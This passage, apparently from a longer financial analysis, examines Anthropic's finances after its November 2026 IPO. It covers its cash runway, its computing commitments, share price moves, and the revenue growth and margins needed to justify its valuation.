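| $81 billion (October's pace) | −$8 billion | −$55 billion | $24 billion |
| $108 billion (a third above) | $19 billion | −$28 billion | $138 billion |

Anthropic could survive four years without any growth, though it would have spent nearly all its money and would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars. After September 2027, it would need about $136 billion a year in sales to cover its costs, 68% more than October's pace. That is well below the $190–200 billion it projected for 2028.

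The calculation leaves out things that could help, such as canceling contracts, and things that could hurt, such as needing more computing than Anthropic has ordered. Mowshowitz expects that it will need more. If sales grew quickly, it certainly would, but it could also afford more.

Epoch AI describes financing deals in which Broadcom and Google agreed to absorb part of lenders' losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack, a data center company, stopped paying. These guarantees make the loans cheaper because lenders trust Broadcom and Google more than a young company. But if demand for Claude fell, Broadcom and Google could lose sales and also have to pay out on the guarantees.

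### Amodei's remark about bankruptcy

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei explained why he would not order $1 trillion a year of computing for Anthropic. The company's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. If this continued from about $10 billion in 2026, revenue could reach $1 trillion within two years, and Anthropic could in theory order computing to match. Fortune quotes his reply: "If I'm just off by a year in that rate of growth," or if growth is fivefold instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt." Critics sometimes cite him as saying that a one-year mistake about growth could bankrupt Anthropic, but he was describing the risk of a purchase he did not plan to make.

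The arithmetic supports him. If the company plans for revenue to grow tenfold a year and the growth comes a year late, it will have only a tenth of the revenue it planned for, or $100 billion against a $1 trillion bill. If revenue instead grows fivefold a year for two years, it will reach $250 billion.

Anthropic's actual commitments for the year to September 2027 are about 7% of that hypothetical purchase. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, and accepts that it may lose customers when it runs short of capacity. The shortage in the third quarter is consistent with that approach. But the commitments have grown since then, and the reliability of a 10th-percentile forecast depends on how well the company judges what can go wrong. Anthropic predicted its own growth very poorly in 2025, although its forecasts were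 too low.

### The November share sale

Investors had talked of a valuation as high as $2.5 trillion, but some large investors objected to the price before the sale (Duprey, 2026, *Anthropic's $2.5 Trillion IPO Dream*). Anthropic first set a range of $70–78 a share, then priced the shares at $83. It sold about 980 million shares and raised roughly $81 billion in the largest IPO on record, and the stock closed just over $97 on its first day, November 19 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

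The price fell to $73.85 the following week, below the IPO price, then recovered to $106.45 on November 30 (AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026)). The latest reported close is $119.68, 62% above its low less than two weeks earlier (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), December 3).

On the first day, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* listed a market value of $1.27 trillion at $96 a share, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. At that share count, the company's value rose by about $600 billion between the low and the latest close. It's hard to believe that its long-term prospects improved that much so quickly.

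A high share price can't show that there is no bubble, because the claim of a bubble is that investors are paying too much. The price would be high whether Anthropic were going to earn enormous profits or buyers wrongly expected it to. Some buyers may have no view about profits and simply hope to resell at a higher price. A fall in the price wouldn't settle the question either, because an investment can lose money even if its price was reasonable given what buyers knew at the time.

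Anthropic's share price is an especially weak guide because so few of its shares trade. The IPO covered about 7% of the company, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers can set the price for all of it. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, notes that insider sales and the end of lock-up periods, during which existing owners agree not to sell, could still bring many more shares to the market. The IPO did, however, give Anthropic enough cash to survive a long slump.

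### How much revenue the price requires

Bernstein and Cummings tried to work out what Anthropic would have to earn to justify a $2 trillion valuation. Their method has three steps:

1. Investors want a 10% return each year, so $2 trillion has to become $3.22 trillion after five years.
2. By then the shares trade at 21.3 times yearly profit, the current average for large US technology companies. Anthropic therefore needs a profit of about $151 billion.
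3. It keeps 30% of revenue as pre-tax profit and pays 21% of that in tax, which leaves a net margin of 23.7%. Dividing $151 billion by 0.237 gives revenue of about $638 billion in 2031.

Bernstein and Cummings published a figure of $519 billion instead. Their assumptions produce that figure if the starting value is about $1.63 trillion, or if the shares have to grow for slightly less than three years. They may have used a starting value within the $1.5–2.0 trillion range they mention for the IPO, but their footnote doesn't state one.

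The discrepancy matters less now that the shares have a market price. At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, about what the company was worth on its first day of trading, the same method gives a required annual revenue of $415 billion. To reach that in five years, Anthropic would have to grow by about 39% a year from its October pace of $81 billion.

| | Share price | Market value | Revenue needed in 2031 | Growth per year |
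|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low in late November | $73.85 | $0.98 trillion | $312 billion | 31% |
| IPO price | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $350 billion | 34% |
| First close | $97.17 | $1.29 trillion | $410 billion | 38% |
| Reported December 3 | $119.68 | $1.58 trillion | $505 billion | 44% |

These figures may be too low, because they leave out shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those due to employees. A New York Times report that Marcus reproduces valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion before the sale. At the prices then under discussion, this implies 17 to 18 billion shares, about a third more than Google Finance's value implies. With that many shares, Anthropic was worth about $1.7 trillion after its first day and would need about $540 billion of revenue. At the latest price it would be worth about $2.1 trillion, so the original test may be close to correct.

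The results also depend heavily on the profit margin and on what investors will pay for each dollar of profit in 2031. The next table starts from $1.3 trillion and shows the revenue needed, with the yearly growth in brackets.

| Net margin | 15 times profit | 21.3 times profit | 30 times profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $930 billion (63%) | $655 billion (52%) | $465 billion (42%) |
| 23.7% | $589 billion (49%) | $415 billion (39%) | $294 billion (29%) |
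| 35% | $399 billion (38%) | $281 billion (28%) | $199 billion (20%) |

The revenue in the worst case is almost five times that in the best, although all of these margins and multiples are plausible for a large technology company. Bernstein and Cummings call their assumptions conservative, meaning generous to Anthropic. Their 30% pre-tax margin is generous, since the median for large technology companies is 23.9%. Their multiple is less clearly so, because a company still growing by 30% a year in 2031 would normally trade at a higher multiple than its industry's average.

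The research firm New Constructs gave a harsher estimate, saying before the accounts were public that Anthropic might be worth only $144 billion (Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). It calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would require twice Nvidia's profits by 2035. But $144 billion is less than two years of sales at October's pace. If Anthropic earned a 23.7% margin on those sales, the shares would cost only about 7.5 times annual profit with no further growth. A price that low makes sense only if Anthropic will never be very profitable or its sales will shrink.

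### The case that the price is fair

The best argument for the valuation is that Anthropic could justify it with much slower growth. Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, while the first-day share price requires growth of only 39% a year for five years. Anthropic was growing faster than that even in August and September, its weakest months of 2026. If revenue doubled over the next year, growth of 27% a year for the following four would be enough.

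Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than discouraging historical comparisons would suggest. Bernstein and Cummings note that Anthropic would need more than 14 times the revenue Google had after five years as a public company, though Google was a far smaller business when it went public. No US company in Epoch AI's search had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales in less than seven years. Anthropic's run rate passed $10 billion in early 2026 and had reached $81 billion by October.

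You and Bye say growth could last because each improvement in AI may open new kinds of work to it, and customers then take years to adopt it. They argue that if OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $300 billion of annual revenue by August 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if the models never improve again. In the fall of 2026, the two companies' combined revenue was running at about $131 billion a year, so it would have to more than double. To reach $415 billion in a trillion-dollar industry, Anthropic would need about 41% of the revenue, somewhat more than its share in 2026.

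Anthropic was preparing to make a more ambitious case to investors, that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered by Fortune (2026). Anthropic would need only about 1.4% of that to support its first-day price. But $30 trillion is close to the yearly output of the US economy, and an estimate that large can be used to justify almost any price. You and Bye's argument is better because it can be tested against the next year of sales.

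The valuation requires a pre-tax margin of 30% as well as growth, and the margin is harder to achieve. Anthropic had an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026. If all other costs fell to 20% of revenue, it could spend no more than 50% on computing. It spent 48% in the second quarter and 58% in the third, so the target is within reach. But Anthropic would have to stay there for years while rivals cut prices and each new model needed more computing to train. Its shareholders also have limited power to insist on profit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance their interests against its public mission, and a single special share gives its founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters.
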